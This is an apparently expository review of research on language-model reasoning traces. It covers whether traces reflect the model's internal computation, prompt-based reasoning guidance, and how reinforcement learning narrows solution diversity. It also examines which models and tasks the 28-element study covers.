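As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace. They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same partial trace and judge whether the model had committed to an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader can, the activations contain information about the answer that the trace doesn't yet show.

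On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, traces often continued after a probe could already predict the final answer. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe put the probability of its eventual answer above 90% from start to finish. An annotator could reasonably label those passages as evaluation, but they had no visible effect on the choice.

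Results differed on GPQA Diamond. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between these rates was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA. For gpt-oss-120b, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text and activations diverged on hard questions too.

A probe can show that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model is using that information or has made a decision. Forcing the model to answer early supports the same conclusion more directly. On MMLU-Redux, this also recovered many of the final answers long before they could be read from the text.

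Changes of direction in a trace seem to partly reflect real uncertainty. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation in 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% of steps in the other traces. These changes were still almost half as frequent in the confident traces, so Boppana and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude in their abstract that the changes occur "almost exclusively" when the model's internal prediction shifts a lot. The changes also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

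### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

A line in a trace can also be correct but reveal little about how the model produced it. When a model writes "226 − 68 = 158", an annotator sees only the subtraction. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four older models get such results when the prompt contains only the two numbers, the operator and an equals sign.

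Researchers replaced the activations of individual parts of the network with values from a different arithmetic problem and measured how much this changed the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and makes the model more likely to answer with a number in that range.

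None of these rules solves the sum alone. Roughly, the network adds up the support for each candidate answer $r$:

$$\text{score}(r) = \sum_n a_n\, v_n(r),$$

where $a_n$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to the sum and $v_n(r)$ is how much it favours $r$. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 160. Only 158 gets support from all three. (The second and third neurons are invented.)

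Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons that follow a given rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The remaining rules presumably kept many answers correct.

The paper calls this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", but these heuristics are far smaller than the ones Pólya or Tversky and Kahneman meant. A model that gets every sum from narrow rules can still reason forward from one sum to the next, so the label "forward chaining" may correctly describe the order of the steps without describing how the model carries out each one. The evidence also comes only from models that predate today's reasoning models and treat a number such as 226 as a single token. Models that process numbers digit by digit might work differently.

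### Whether the words matter

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, from July 2026, describes how much researchers disagree about traces. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies AI planning at Arizona State University, compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. In this view, the words make a good answer more likely to come up, but they don't have to describe any reasoning.

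Quanta Magazine reports several results suggesting that a trace may not show the strategy the model used. Kambhampati's lab replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without hurting performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable reasoning. Another study found that 30% to 60% of the steps in open reasoning models' traces had minimal causal effect on answers to mathematics questions.

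The results with dots and irrelevant traces seem to conflict with those of Ballon and colleagues, who found that random tokens didn't help and that traces for other questions often hurt. Perhaps some models can learn to use meaningless text, while the Qwen3 and gpt-oss models mostly depend on content. If so, whether the words matter depends on the model and task.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons "like a human would". He dismissed Apple's puzzle results as a training quirk in now-obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily check whether the newest models' traces are more faithful, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish them in raw form.

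A better reply to the sceptics is that traces contain more of the computation when a problem needs many steps. A network can do only limited work per token, so in a long calculation it may have to write down intermediate results to build on them. It can recall a historical term without writing down any intermediate results.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models rely on their traces more when tasks are harder. They took correct answers with at least three reasoning steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. In a word problem, for example, they might change a 2 to a 7. They counted how often the model then gave a wrong answer.

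For Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, this happened in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on the knowledge questions of MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without any alteration was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9% respectively. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same trend.

The type of alteration also differed, because the word problems had changed numbers or operators while the other questions had misleading statements. Jia and Mu therefore tried misleading statements on the word problems, which led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases. Numerical changes to the multistep arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases. Jia and Mu attribute nearly all of the explained variation to task difficulty. However, misleading statements led to wrong answers in only about a fifth to a quarter of cases on BIG-Bench Hard's computational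 tasks, including multistep arithmetic, so the type of alteration matters there too.

A model may also follow an altered step because the task is too hard for it to notice the error, not because it needs the trace more. A model that notices and corrects the error is still using the text. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the experiment, left fewer errors uncorrected and showed a weaker effect of difficulty. It is plausible that models need the trace more on harder tasks, and this fits the contrast between recall and graduate-level science in DeepSeek-R1, but the experiment supports it mainly for small models without special training in reasoning.

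### Which claims about defaults survive

Claims about what models write don't depend on whether the traces are faithful. If the kinds of reasoning a model clearly mentions are fewer in a case analysis than in a story problem, that difference exists whatever happens inside the model. The profiles of coding agents don't depend on faithfulness either, because they record actions rather than explanations.

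The claim that models start constructing a solution before they have represented the problem is harder to defend as a claim about their strategy than as a claim about what they write. On a recall question, the model may have the answer before it writes the first sentence, in which case the opening only reflects how it usually presents answers. On a hard question, the model usually writes the opening before it has settled on an answer, and the opening can affect that answer. Even then, the model may have identified the relevant features of the problem without writing them down.

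Comparisons between easy and hard problems are the most likely to mislead if traces don't show the strategy the model used. Qwen3-32B spent a far larger share of its tokens on verification in school word problems than in olympiad problems, but it may have settled most of the easy answers before it began checking. If so, the text served different purposes in the two sets, and the difference in labels doesn't show that the model solved the problems differently. Many failed traces also read smoothly, which is another reason not to judge the underlying reasoning by how a trace reads.

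Claims that a model relies on surface cues are better supported when researchers test them by changing the question. If swapping two place names changes which answers a model gets wrong, the order of the names has influenced it, whatever reasons it writes. Similarly, the evidence that models choose board-game moves without much regard for lookahead comes largely from the moves they played.

Researchers have largely not tested whether a trace affects the model's answer to a dilemma, because the main experiments use questions with definite answers. They could adapt the truncation test to a dilemma, such as who should get the last intensive-care bed, by asking the model for a verdict after each tenth of its trace. If the verdict were the same with no trace as with the full one, and altering an argument partway through didn't change it either, the written weighing of considerations would probably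 be an explanation of the verdict rather than the way the model reached it.

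## Whether models can be moved off their defaults

Researchers have used instructions and changes in training to test whether models can adopt better strategies than their defaults. Instructions make the strongest open-weight models more accurate on some types of problem, though perhaps not by changing their strategy. The training experiments give a better idea of where defaults come from. A model seems to need certain habits before training can build on them, and training then tends to make it rely on fewer approaches.

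### Turning successful traces into instructions

Li and colleagues call their instructions test-time reasoning guidance. For each type of problem, they started from the successful topology, a graph of seven elements that tend to occur with correct answers. A program lists the graph's elements in plain text and adds a line for each link. It writes "A → B" if B follows A, "A (contains) B" if B happens within A, and "A (parallel with) B" if they happen together.

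The graph for dilemmas begins with selective attention. Compositionality, productivity (generating many possibilities from a few ideas), sequential organisation and strategy selection follow in parallel. Logical coherence and adaptive detail management (looking more or less closely as needed) come last, also in parallel.

The researchers gave this text to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked it to write a prompt that makes each element easy to carry out on that type of problem. They then put the same prompt before every problem of that type. The prompts range from 344 words for story problems to 1,215 for dilemmas, and each gives a goal and five concrete actions for every element.

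If the question is who should get the last intensive-care bed, the model in the first phase has to identify the central conflict, here between order of arrival and chance of survival, and set aside details that are upsetting but don't affect the choice. In the second phase, it combines the considerations into one account, looks for further options, such as moving a recovering patient to another ward, and chooses a way to settle the conflict. In the third, it examines the decisive details and checks that its conclusion is consistent. The prompt also requires the final answer in JSON, a standard data format.

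### What the guidance gained

The experiment covered 15 open-weight models and 11 types of problem, with 50 problems for each combination. Half were problems that the model had originally answered correctly and half were ones it had got wrong, so that the researchers could see both repairs and damage. GPT-4.1 graded the answers with and without guidance. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the models grouped by their ordinary accuracy:

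| Type of problem | Weakest five | Middle five | Strongest five | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 types | −3.6 | +1.0 | +5.3 | +0.9 |
| Well-structured | −2.7 | +4.7 | +5.9 | +2.6 |
| Ill-structured | +0.8 | +2.7 | +9.7 | +4.4 |
| – Dilemmas | +3.2 | +8.0 | +18.8 | +10.0 |
| – Case analyses | +5.6 | +3.6 | +8.4 | +5.9 |
| – Design | −6.4 | −3.6 | +2.0 | −2.7 |
| Decision-making | −10.8 | −3.6 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
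| Factual recall | −6.4 | +4.8 | +6.8 | +1.7 |

Across all models, the paper reports a gain on well-structured problems of 1.6 points in its text but 2.6 points in its table. The 2.6 figure is probably right, because it matches the average of the three well-structured types in the table.

Guidance helped the strongest group most on ill-structured problems, but only because of its gains on dilemmas. The group's average gain on the other two ill-structured types was 5.2 points, slightly less than on well-structured problems. Models within the same group also differed widely. Olmo-3-32B, in the middle group, gained 9.1 points overall, more than any of the strongest five. Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B, in the weakest group, gained 30 points on dilemmas and lost 36 on story problems.

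These results are much smaller than the "up to 60%" in the abstract of the first version. That figure was a best case and apparently a relative gain: a rise in accuracy from 30% to 48% is a relative gain of 60%, but a gain of 18 points. The best case comes from 165 combinations of 15 models and 11 types, and with only 50 problems in each, some will show large changes by chance. In the current version, the best combination gained 34 points, the worst lost 36, and the average change was 0.9 points. The first version also reported losses of 72% for two small models on algorithmic problems, but did not include them in its abstract.

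### Whether models have abilities they don't use

Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have the elements that predict success but don't use them on their own. The guidance contains no answers, so any additional correct answers must come from the model. However, the guidance contains more than a sequence of steps. For instance, the dilemma prompt includes good advice from Claude to separate genuine conflicts from those that disappear once the assumptions are clear. A model that benefits from this advice can follow it, but might never have arrived at it alone.

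The experiment compares guidance with no guidance, not with a different prompt of the same length, so any long and careful set of instructions might have helped. The strongest models gained 6.8 points on factual recall, where there is little strategy to choose, which hints at some general effect. A better control would be a prompt that Claude wrote from the typical topology instead of the successful one. If that prompt helped just as much, the order of moves would not explain the gains.

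Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers for problems without a checkable solution. An answer that follows Claude's instructions may resemble Claude's own answer, and the judge may reward the resemblance. The experiment didn't test this. Such an effect can't explain gains on problems with known solutions, but it could explain part of the gain on dilemmas, which is the largest in the table.

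Because of how the researchers chose the problems, luck alone could also produce gains for strong models and losses for weak ones. Suppose a model gets any dilemma right nine times out of ten and fails at random. If half the problems in a sample are ones it happened to get wrong, its original answers score 50%, but asking the same questions again would raise its score to about 90% without any guidance. Similarly, a model that usually fails would score lower the second time if half the problems were ones it happened to get right. The two smallest models ordinarily solve about 17% of dilemmas, and their scores on dilemmas fell by 20 and 22 points with guidance.

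This matters only if the unguided scores come from the original answers, and Li and colleagues leave that unclear. With the original answers and grades, the strongest group would have started at about 53%, slightly above half because some models had too few wrong answers to fill their share. The reported starting point is 59.0%, which suggests the researchers either sampled new answers or regraded the old ones. Only new answers would rule out luck. But luck can't explain the whole pattern, because the strongest models ordinarily solve about three quarters of algorithmic problems and gained only 1.2 points on them.

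The gain of 18.8 points would not carry over to an ordinary set of dilemmas. The five strongest models already solve an average of 89% of the dilemmas in the full collection, so they could gain at most 11 points.

The first version of the paper was more cautious on this point than the current one. It left open whether the guidance draws out real abilities or simply helps models retrieve reasoning patterns stored from training. The guidance also depends on someone other than the model to identify the type of problem. Even if all the gains are real, they show that strong models can follow a better strategy when told to, not that the models can recognise when they need one.

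### Habits a model needs before training

Developers can also change a model's habits by training it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that were rewarded, usually the ones with a correct final answer.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why this works so much better for some models than for others. They gave two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical training on Countdown, which works like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is

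$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32.$$

Both models started at a similarly low level. By the end, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the models' traces: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and backward chaining. In the example, a player who chains backward might notice that 32 is 4 × 8 and then try to make 8 from the other three numbers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama, and Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking.

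To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen combinations of these habits. They briefly trained Llama on the solutions before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Llama improved substantially when primed with backtracking, alone or combined with other habits, and its progress could match Qwen's.

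Two controls make this result convincing. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, Llama still scored 30% to 35%, no better than before, so the gain didn't come merely from writing more. Priming with wrong solutions that showed the right habits worked as well as priming with correct ones, so Llama didn't need to copy correct answers.

When the examples contained all four habits, the reinforcement learning that followed strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. But each of those last two survived when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Whether a habit becomes part of a model's default can therefore depend on which other habits are available, as well as on whether it is useful.

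Labels can miss some of these changes. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations one after another, without comment, until it found the right one. An annotator would find less verification in the later traces, although the model was still testing its solutions.

The priming used Countdown solutions, so it might have taught Llama something useful only in that game. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues also trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages, rewritten to be rich in the four habits. After reinforcement learning, this version also performed about as well as Qwen, while one trained on pages with few of the habits improved little. Llama can therefore learn the habits from mathematical text that isn't about Countdown, though the final test was still Countdown, and the researchers expect other tasks to favour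 other habits.

The experiment is good evidence that early habits affect what a small model can learn from reinforcement learning, at least in one game. It also fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that models check their work less on ill-structured problems because of their training.

Research attention may be similarly uneven. Li and colleagues surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 54% deliberately included verification in their research design, compared with 13% for self-awareness and 9% for backward chaining. These percentages don't represent the field, because the researchers searched for each element separately and took a fixed number of papers from each search.

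### Whether training narrows the range of solutions

Reinforcement learning can make a model more accurate while leaving it with fewer ways to succeed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, then for a single problem

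$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model (the model before reinforcement learning) solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 80% and lowers the rate on B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model never solves B. Training has lowered the average pass@256 (the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts) from 96% to 50%.

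Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than base models with one attempt or a few, but base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

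With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right answer by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the base models' lead on those problems, and lucky guesses are even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

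Yue and colleagues also argue that trained models use only reasoning that their base models could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model couldn't. The base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but that analysis used only two problems. Making the trained model's output more random didn't restore the lost range, so more predictable wording doesn't fully explain the narrowing.

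Training a model to imitate a stronger one had the opposite effect. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. At least eight of the 16 text models in the 28-element study were also trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so their defaults may come from DeepSeek-R1 and not from reinforcement learning of their own.

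Others dispute what the fall in pass@k means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute it to continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If a model succeeds once in eight attempts during training, its estimated chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{256} \approx 1.$$

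More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256 but still makes the favoured solutions more dominant. They argue that this biases the measure against trained models, so a fall in the average doesn't prove that a model has learned no new reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) goes further and claims that reinforcement learning with a suitable curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

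This dispute is mainly about whether training adds new abilities. Training also concentrates a model's attempts on fewer solutions, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues accept, and this matters more for default strategies.

### Counting strategies

The number of problems a model can solve measures its strategies only indirectly. A model might stop solving a problem because it has abandoned a method, or because it now makes a mistake in a method it still uses. Several studies from 2026 therefore examine the variety of solutions directly.

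*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) uses tasks with several correct answers and a program that identifies which one the model found. Reinforcement learning concentrated the models on fewer correct answers, even when accuracy held steady or improved. The leading models were already highly concentrated too, so the problem isn't limited to small research models. However, a model that repeatedly gives the same correct answer isn't necessarily using one strategy, since different methods can lead to the same answer.

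*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares correct solutions from a Qwen2.5 model before and after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. All three of the paper's diversity measures fell on six mathematics collections. In this comparison, diversity fell most on easy problems. One measure fell by 35% on the school-level problems of GSM8K but by only 8% on OlympiadBench, a much harder collection.

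The most direct count of strategies comes from *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to preserve diversity. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted 16 solutions to each of 50 problems by their mathematical approach, ignoring differences in wording or order of calculation. The base model used the most approaches, the model trained with the new method used fewer, and the model trained with GRPO used the fewest. The count includes coherent approaches that led to wrong answers, so losing some of them may not have been harmful. The paper warns that the sample is small and that the count depends on one judge.

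*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines where in a solution the narrowing happens. It returns to Countdown, where a program can list every valid solution, and groups the solutions by their first number and operation. This separates solutions that a model never starts from those it starts but fails to finish. The narrowing happens mainly at the start. That would fit a default opening, but the grouping is cruder than one by strategy. Solutions that begin with 30 − 25 and 3 + 30 fall into different groups, although both may be making 8 to multiply by 4.

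Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of narrowing is consistent with their finding that models start solving before they have represented the problem. They can't tell from their collection whether training caused this behavior, because it contains no base models for comparison. The training experiments reward answers that a program can check, so they provide little evidence about how models come to approach dilemmas.

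*Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes three ways researchers are trying to prevent the narrowing: penalising a model's output for being too predictable, rewarding success over a group of attempts instead of a single one, and changing the training data or settings. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, used a different method, which resembles reasoning guidance but is applied during training.

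In experiments with models from the Qwen and Phi families, five common versions of reinforcement learning eventually caused a sudden drop in accuracy on the 2026 AIME. The proposed explanation is that training concentrates on one strategy until the model has too few strategies left to solve varied problems. The mathematical argument for this explanation depends on assumptions about the size and number of training steps.

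To prevent the collapse, another language model writes several short openings for each training problem, each naming a different method. For a geometry problem, one might suggest coordinates and another similar triangles. The model being trained practises with all of them, and an extra term in the training objective stops any one method from dominating. Compared with other training methods, this raised accuracy by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models. These are best cases, like the 60% in the first version of the 28-element study. In the final tests, the trained models had to propose their own methods, so the improvement can't have come from instructions in the prompt.

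## Which models and tasks the evidence covers

In the current version of the 28-element study, Li and colleagues ranked the elements by how often they appear in each model's traces. The rankings are almost identical across models, with a correlation of 0.92. Logical coherence, sequential organisation and forward chaining are among the most frequent elements in every model. The models differ mainly in how much they write and how densely the elements occur. However, 11 of the 16 text models are DeepSeek-R1 or its descendants. A model trained on another model's traces can pick up its habits, so agreement among these models is weaker evidence than agreement among models trained independently.

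### Eleven models from one line

Model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, show how these models descend from R1. DeepSeek used reasoning data from R1 to train six smaller models built on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. For one of the six, NVIDIA lists a training set of 800,000 samples curated with R1. simplescaling trained s1.1-32B on a thousand examples with traces from R1, and the card for *OpenThinker-32B* describes a training set of about 114,000 examples distilled from R1. The card for Nous Research's *DeepHermes 3* calls the model's reasoning "distilled from R1". The last model, Agentica's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, descends from R1 indirectly, since Agentica made it by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model.

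| Text models in the 28-element study | Number | Built on | Link to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | DeepSeek's own model | The source |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 4 | Qwen2.5 | Trained on its traces |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 2 | Llama 3 | Trained on its traces |
| s1.1-32B, OpenThinker-32B | 2 | Qwen2.5 | Trained on its traces |
| DeepHermes-3 | 1 | Llama 3 | Distilled from it |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Inherited from the distilled model |
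| Qwen3 | 3 | Qwen3 | None established |
| Olmo 3 | 2 | Olmo 3 | None established |

Ten of the 16 models also come from Alibaba's Qwen series. Three are Qwen3 models, and the other seven are descendants of R1 that started from a Qwen2.5 model.

In its model card, DeepSeek says the goal was to transfer "reasoning patterns" from large models to small ones, and claims that small models do better with these patterns than with those they discover through reinforcement learning. If the training worked, we would therefore expect the descendants to have similar profiles.

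Comparing two simplescaling models would be a good test of how much the teacher matters. s1-32B learned from Gemini's traces and s1.1-32B from R1's, on the same thousand problems. In simplescaling's evaluation, the change of teacher raised the score on the first 2025 AIME paper from four to nine of its 15 problems. The 28-element study includes only s1.1. If labelling s1's traces gave the same profile as s1.1's, training on R1's traces would be an unlikely explanation for that profile.

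### What a correlation of 0.92 means

Shared ancestry can't account for all of the similarity. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, of which 59 are within one of the three lines (R1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3) and 61 are between lines. Suppose that 0.92 is the average over all pairs, and that models within a line agree perfectly. The average for pairs from different lines would then be

$$\frac{120 \times 0.92 - 59}{61} \approx 0.84.$$

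Any less agreement within the lines would push this figure up. Models from different lines therefore rank the elements similarly too.

But so do people. Li and colleagues published average scores for each element on the 30 problems that both people and models solved. Ranking the 28 elements by these averages, and writing $d$ for the difference between an element's rank in people and its rank in models, gives a rank correlation of

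$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{28\,(28^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 570}{21{,}924} \approx 0.84.$$

The two calculations aren't strictly comparable, because the second uses group averages, a different measure of frequency and far fewer problems. Still, if people and models agree this closely, a high correlation between models is weak evidence that they share a strategy. Much of the correlation may only reflect that some elements are common in almost any reasoning. Anyone who solves a problem aloud is usually coherent and puts steps in order, but only sometimes backtracks. GPT-4.1 labelled all the traces with the same instructions, so any tendency to mark certain elements everywhere would also make the rankings more alike.

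Shared ancestry is a more serious problem for the claim about how models begin. Li and colleagues pooled traces from all the models to find the typical opening. Forward chaining came first in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis-solution problems. But R1 and its descendants produced 69% of the text traces, so the typical opening could mostly reflect how those models begin. Computing it separately for each model lineage would settle this without new data.

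Models descended from R1 vary in how many elements they use. Thirteen of the text models make meaningful use of at least 25. The three exceptions all descend from R1: DeepScaleR uses 15, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B uses 16 and DeepHermes-3 uses eight. The first two probably use fewer because they are small. DeepHermes-3 has 8 billion parameters, as do other models that use at least 25 elements. According to Nous Research, it reasons at length only when given a particular system prompt, so its profile may depend heavily on how researchers run it.

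DeepScaleR and the model it came from also provide the collection's closest comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 57.9% to 65.1% on story problems and barely changed on factual recall (22.2% and 22.3%), while the number of elements in use did not increase (16 before, 15 after). A single pair of very small models can't show what reinforcement learning usually does.

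### What Qwen3 and Olmo 3 add

Among the text models, independent confirmation could come only from the three Qwen3 models and the two Olmo 3 models. The Qwen3 models share a developer, so they count more as one family than as three separate cases.

Models from different families may not be independent evidence either. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a training stage in which the base model learns to produce explicit reasoning from Dolci Think SFT, a dataset of thinking traces. Another model or a person has to write such traces, and if R1 or one of its descendants wrote many of them, Olmo 3 would have learned its habits from the same source as the others. The same could be true of Qwen3 if it was trained on such traces.

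The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reached nearly all of its final accuracy on the MATH collection before reinforcement learning. It scored 94.4% after learning to imitate the traces and 95.1% at the end of training. Li and colleagues suggest labelling one model's traces at successive stages of training to find out where each element comes from. Olmo 3 would suit this well, because its developers report results after imitation, after preference tuning and at the end of training.

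It would be useful to add OpenAI's gpt-oss to the 28-element study, since Marjanović and colleagues found that it reasons quite differently from R1. If its ranking of elements still matched those of the other models, that would suggest the ranking does not reflect differences that other methods detect.

### Sound and images

The audio results come from one model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, which Li and colleagues describe as the only open-weight audio-language model with a thinking mode. They used 4,660 problems on which it produced a trace. The first version of the study counted 4,917 problems, so they apparently dropped about 5% because the model produced no trace for them.

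The audio model's profile falls within the range of the text models and has the same three most frequent elements. This is only one model, and its family is already in the text sample, so the result can't show that audio models in general reason this way. The range of problems is also narrow, since two thirds of them were factual recall in the first version's classification. Giving the same model written transcripts of the recordings would help separate the effect of sound from the effect of the questions.

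The image traces are a different kind of evidence. Li and colleagues took 18,000 of them from Zebra-CoT, a dataset of image problems paired with curated reasoning, drawing 1,000 from each of its 18 task types. Some come from existing collections of mathematics, physics, coding and chess. For the rest, the dataset's creators wrote templates and had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refine the results, which was meant to make the traces more diverse and coherent, according to the first version of the study.

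The study's 18 models are 16 text models, one audio model and a set of curated traces counted as one more. Without the curated traces, 174,212 traces from 17 models remain. Diversity and coherence are among the properties the study measures, so finding them in the curated traces is unsurprising. GPT-4.1 also labelled the traces, including ones it had helped to write.

The image traces show what a model trained on this dataset would learn to imitate, including frequent spatial organisation. Finding out whether models reason about images this way would require traces that the models wrote themselves.

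### Mostly procedures and facts

Of the problems in the study, 47% are algorithmic and 27% are factual recall. These shares count each problem once, but each text problem has traces from 16 models, while each audio or image problem has only one. Text therefore accounts for 88% of the traces. Text problems are also more heavily algorithmic than the full set, at about 57%, and another 27% are factual recall.

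The rest of the text collection has few problems of some types, with 89 decision-making problems, 115 troubleshooting problems, 84 diagnosis-solution problems and 67 logic puzzles. For example, the finding that models tend to open diagnosis-solution problems with forward chaining is based on just 84 problems. Sixteen models solved each one, producing 1,344 traces, but more traces of the same problems can't make up for a small or unusual selection.

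Ill-structured problems are central to the claim that models narrow their repertoire, which attracted the most attention. The collection has only 539 of these problems in text, and nine each in audio and images. With 16 models, the text problems give about 8,600 of the 192,212 traces, or 4.5%.

GeneralThought, the main source of text problems, contains almost no dilemmas, so Li and colleagues took 290 claims about biomedicine and geopolitics from a dataset called ClaimSpect and rewrote them as questions, most of which became dilemmas. An invented example is whether economic sanctions do more harm than good. Answering such a question means weighing contested evidence and values, but nobody has to act on the answer. Dilemmas that require a decision, such as which patient gets the last intensive-care bed or whether to report a friend's mistake at work, may call for different reasoning.

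The DeepSeek-R1 traces also come from different sources. Li and colleagues reused the traces released with GeneralThought and generated new ones only for the ClaimSpect questions. If the settings differed, that could explain some of the apparent change in R1's reasoning between well-structured problems and dilemmas.

### Work that takes many turns

None of the problems requires a model to act, observe the result and act again. Jonassen's typology has a category for such problems, strategic performance, which includes flying an aircraft and teaching a class. In the first version of the study, the models that sorted the problems often considered this category but found no problem that fitted it. One reason given for rejecting it was that a problem involved "offline planning" with perfect information. Li and colleagues dropped the category from the current version because it requires interaction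 with an environment.

This leaves out much of what agents do when they work for hours. An agent trying to find out why a website has become slow may look through the server's records, suspect the database, change a setting and discover that the site is now even slower. A good agent has to decide when it knows enough to make a change, notice that its first theory was wrong, and remember an hour later what it has already tried. A model answering a single question gets all its information at the start, so its trace can't show how it handles any of this.

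What counts as a poor default may also be different for an agent. Starting on a solution before identifying the relevant features looks hasty when the question contains all the facts. In the website example, trying something may be the quickest way to find out which features are relevant. The order that works best on single questions might therefore be worse for an agent, but nobody can tell from this collection.

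The measures themselves would need changing for long tasks. An element scores at most 2 however often it appears, and over several hours an agent is likely to use almost all 28 at least once. The adjustment for length would then lower the scores of every long run. For a record of 100,000 words, the highest possible adjusted score for an element is

$$2 \times \frac{\log 368}{\log 100{,}000} \approx 1.03,$$

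about half of what a trace of median length can get. A study of long tasks would have to record when an agent uses an element and what happened just before, as well as whether the element appears.

The collections of coding-agent runs only partly fill the gap because they record actions, which don't always show why the agent took them. For example, an agent that opens six files before editing one may be working out what the problem is, or it may open that many regardless of the task.

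### Closed and newer models

In the first version of the study, Li and colleagues said they left out commercial models such as Gemini and GPT-4 because these provide only summaries of their reasoning. Working from a summary can greatly change the labels. For the trace about the tennis tournament, a summary might read "Adding the matches in each round gives 63." This would keep the forward chaining but omit the verification, so an annotator could not tell that the first total was wrong.

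According to Quanta Magazine, the leading developers still kept their raw traces private in July 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, is a partial exception among closed models because Apple's researchers extracted attempted solutions from its traces. For newer closed models, outsiders have to rely on actions, final answers and experiments that alter the question. Developers could keep the traces private but apply published labels to them internally, then report how often each labeled element appears and which comes first.

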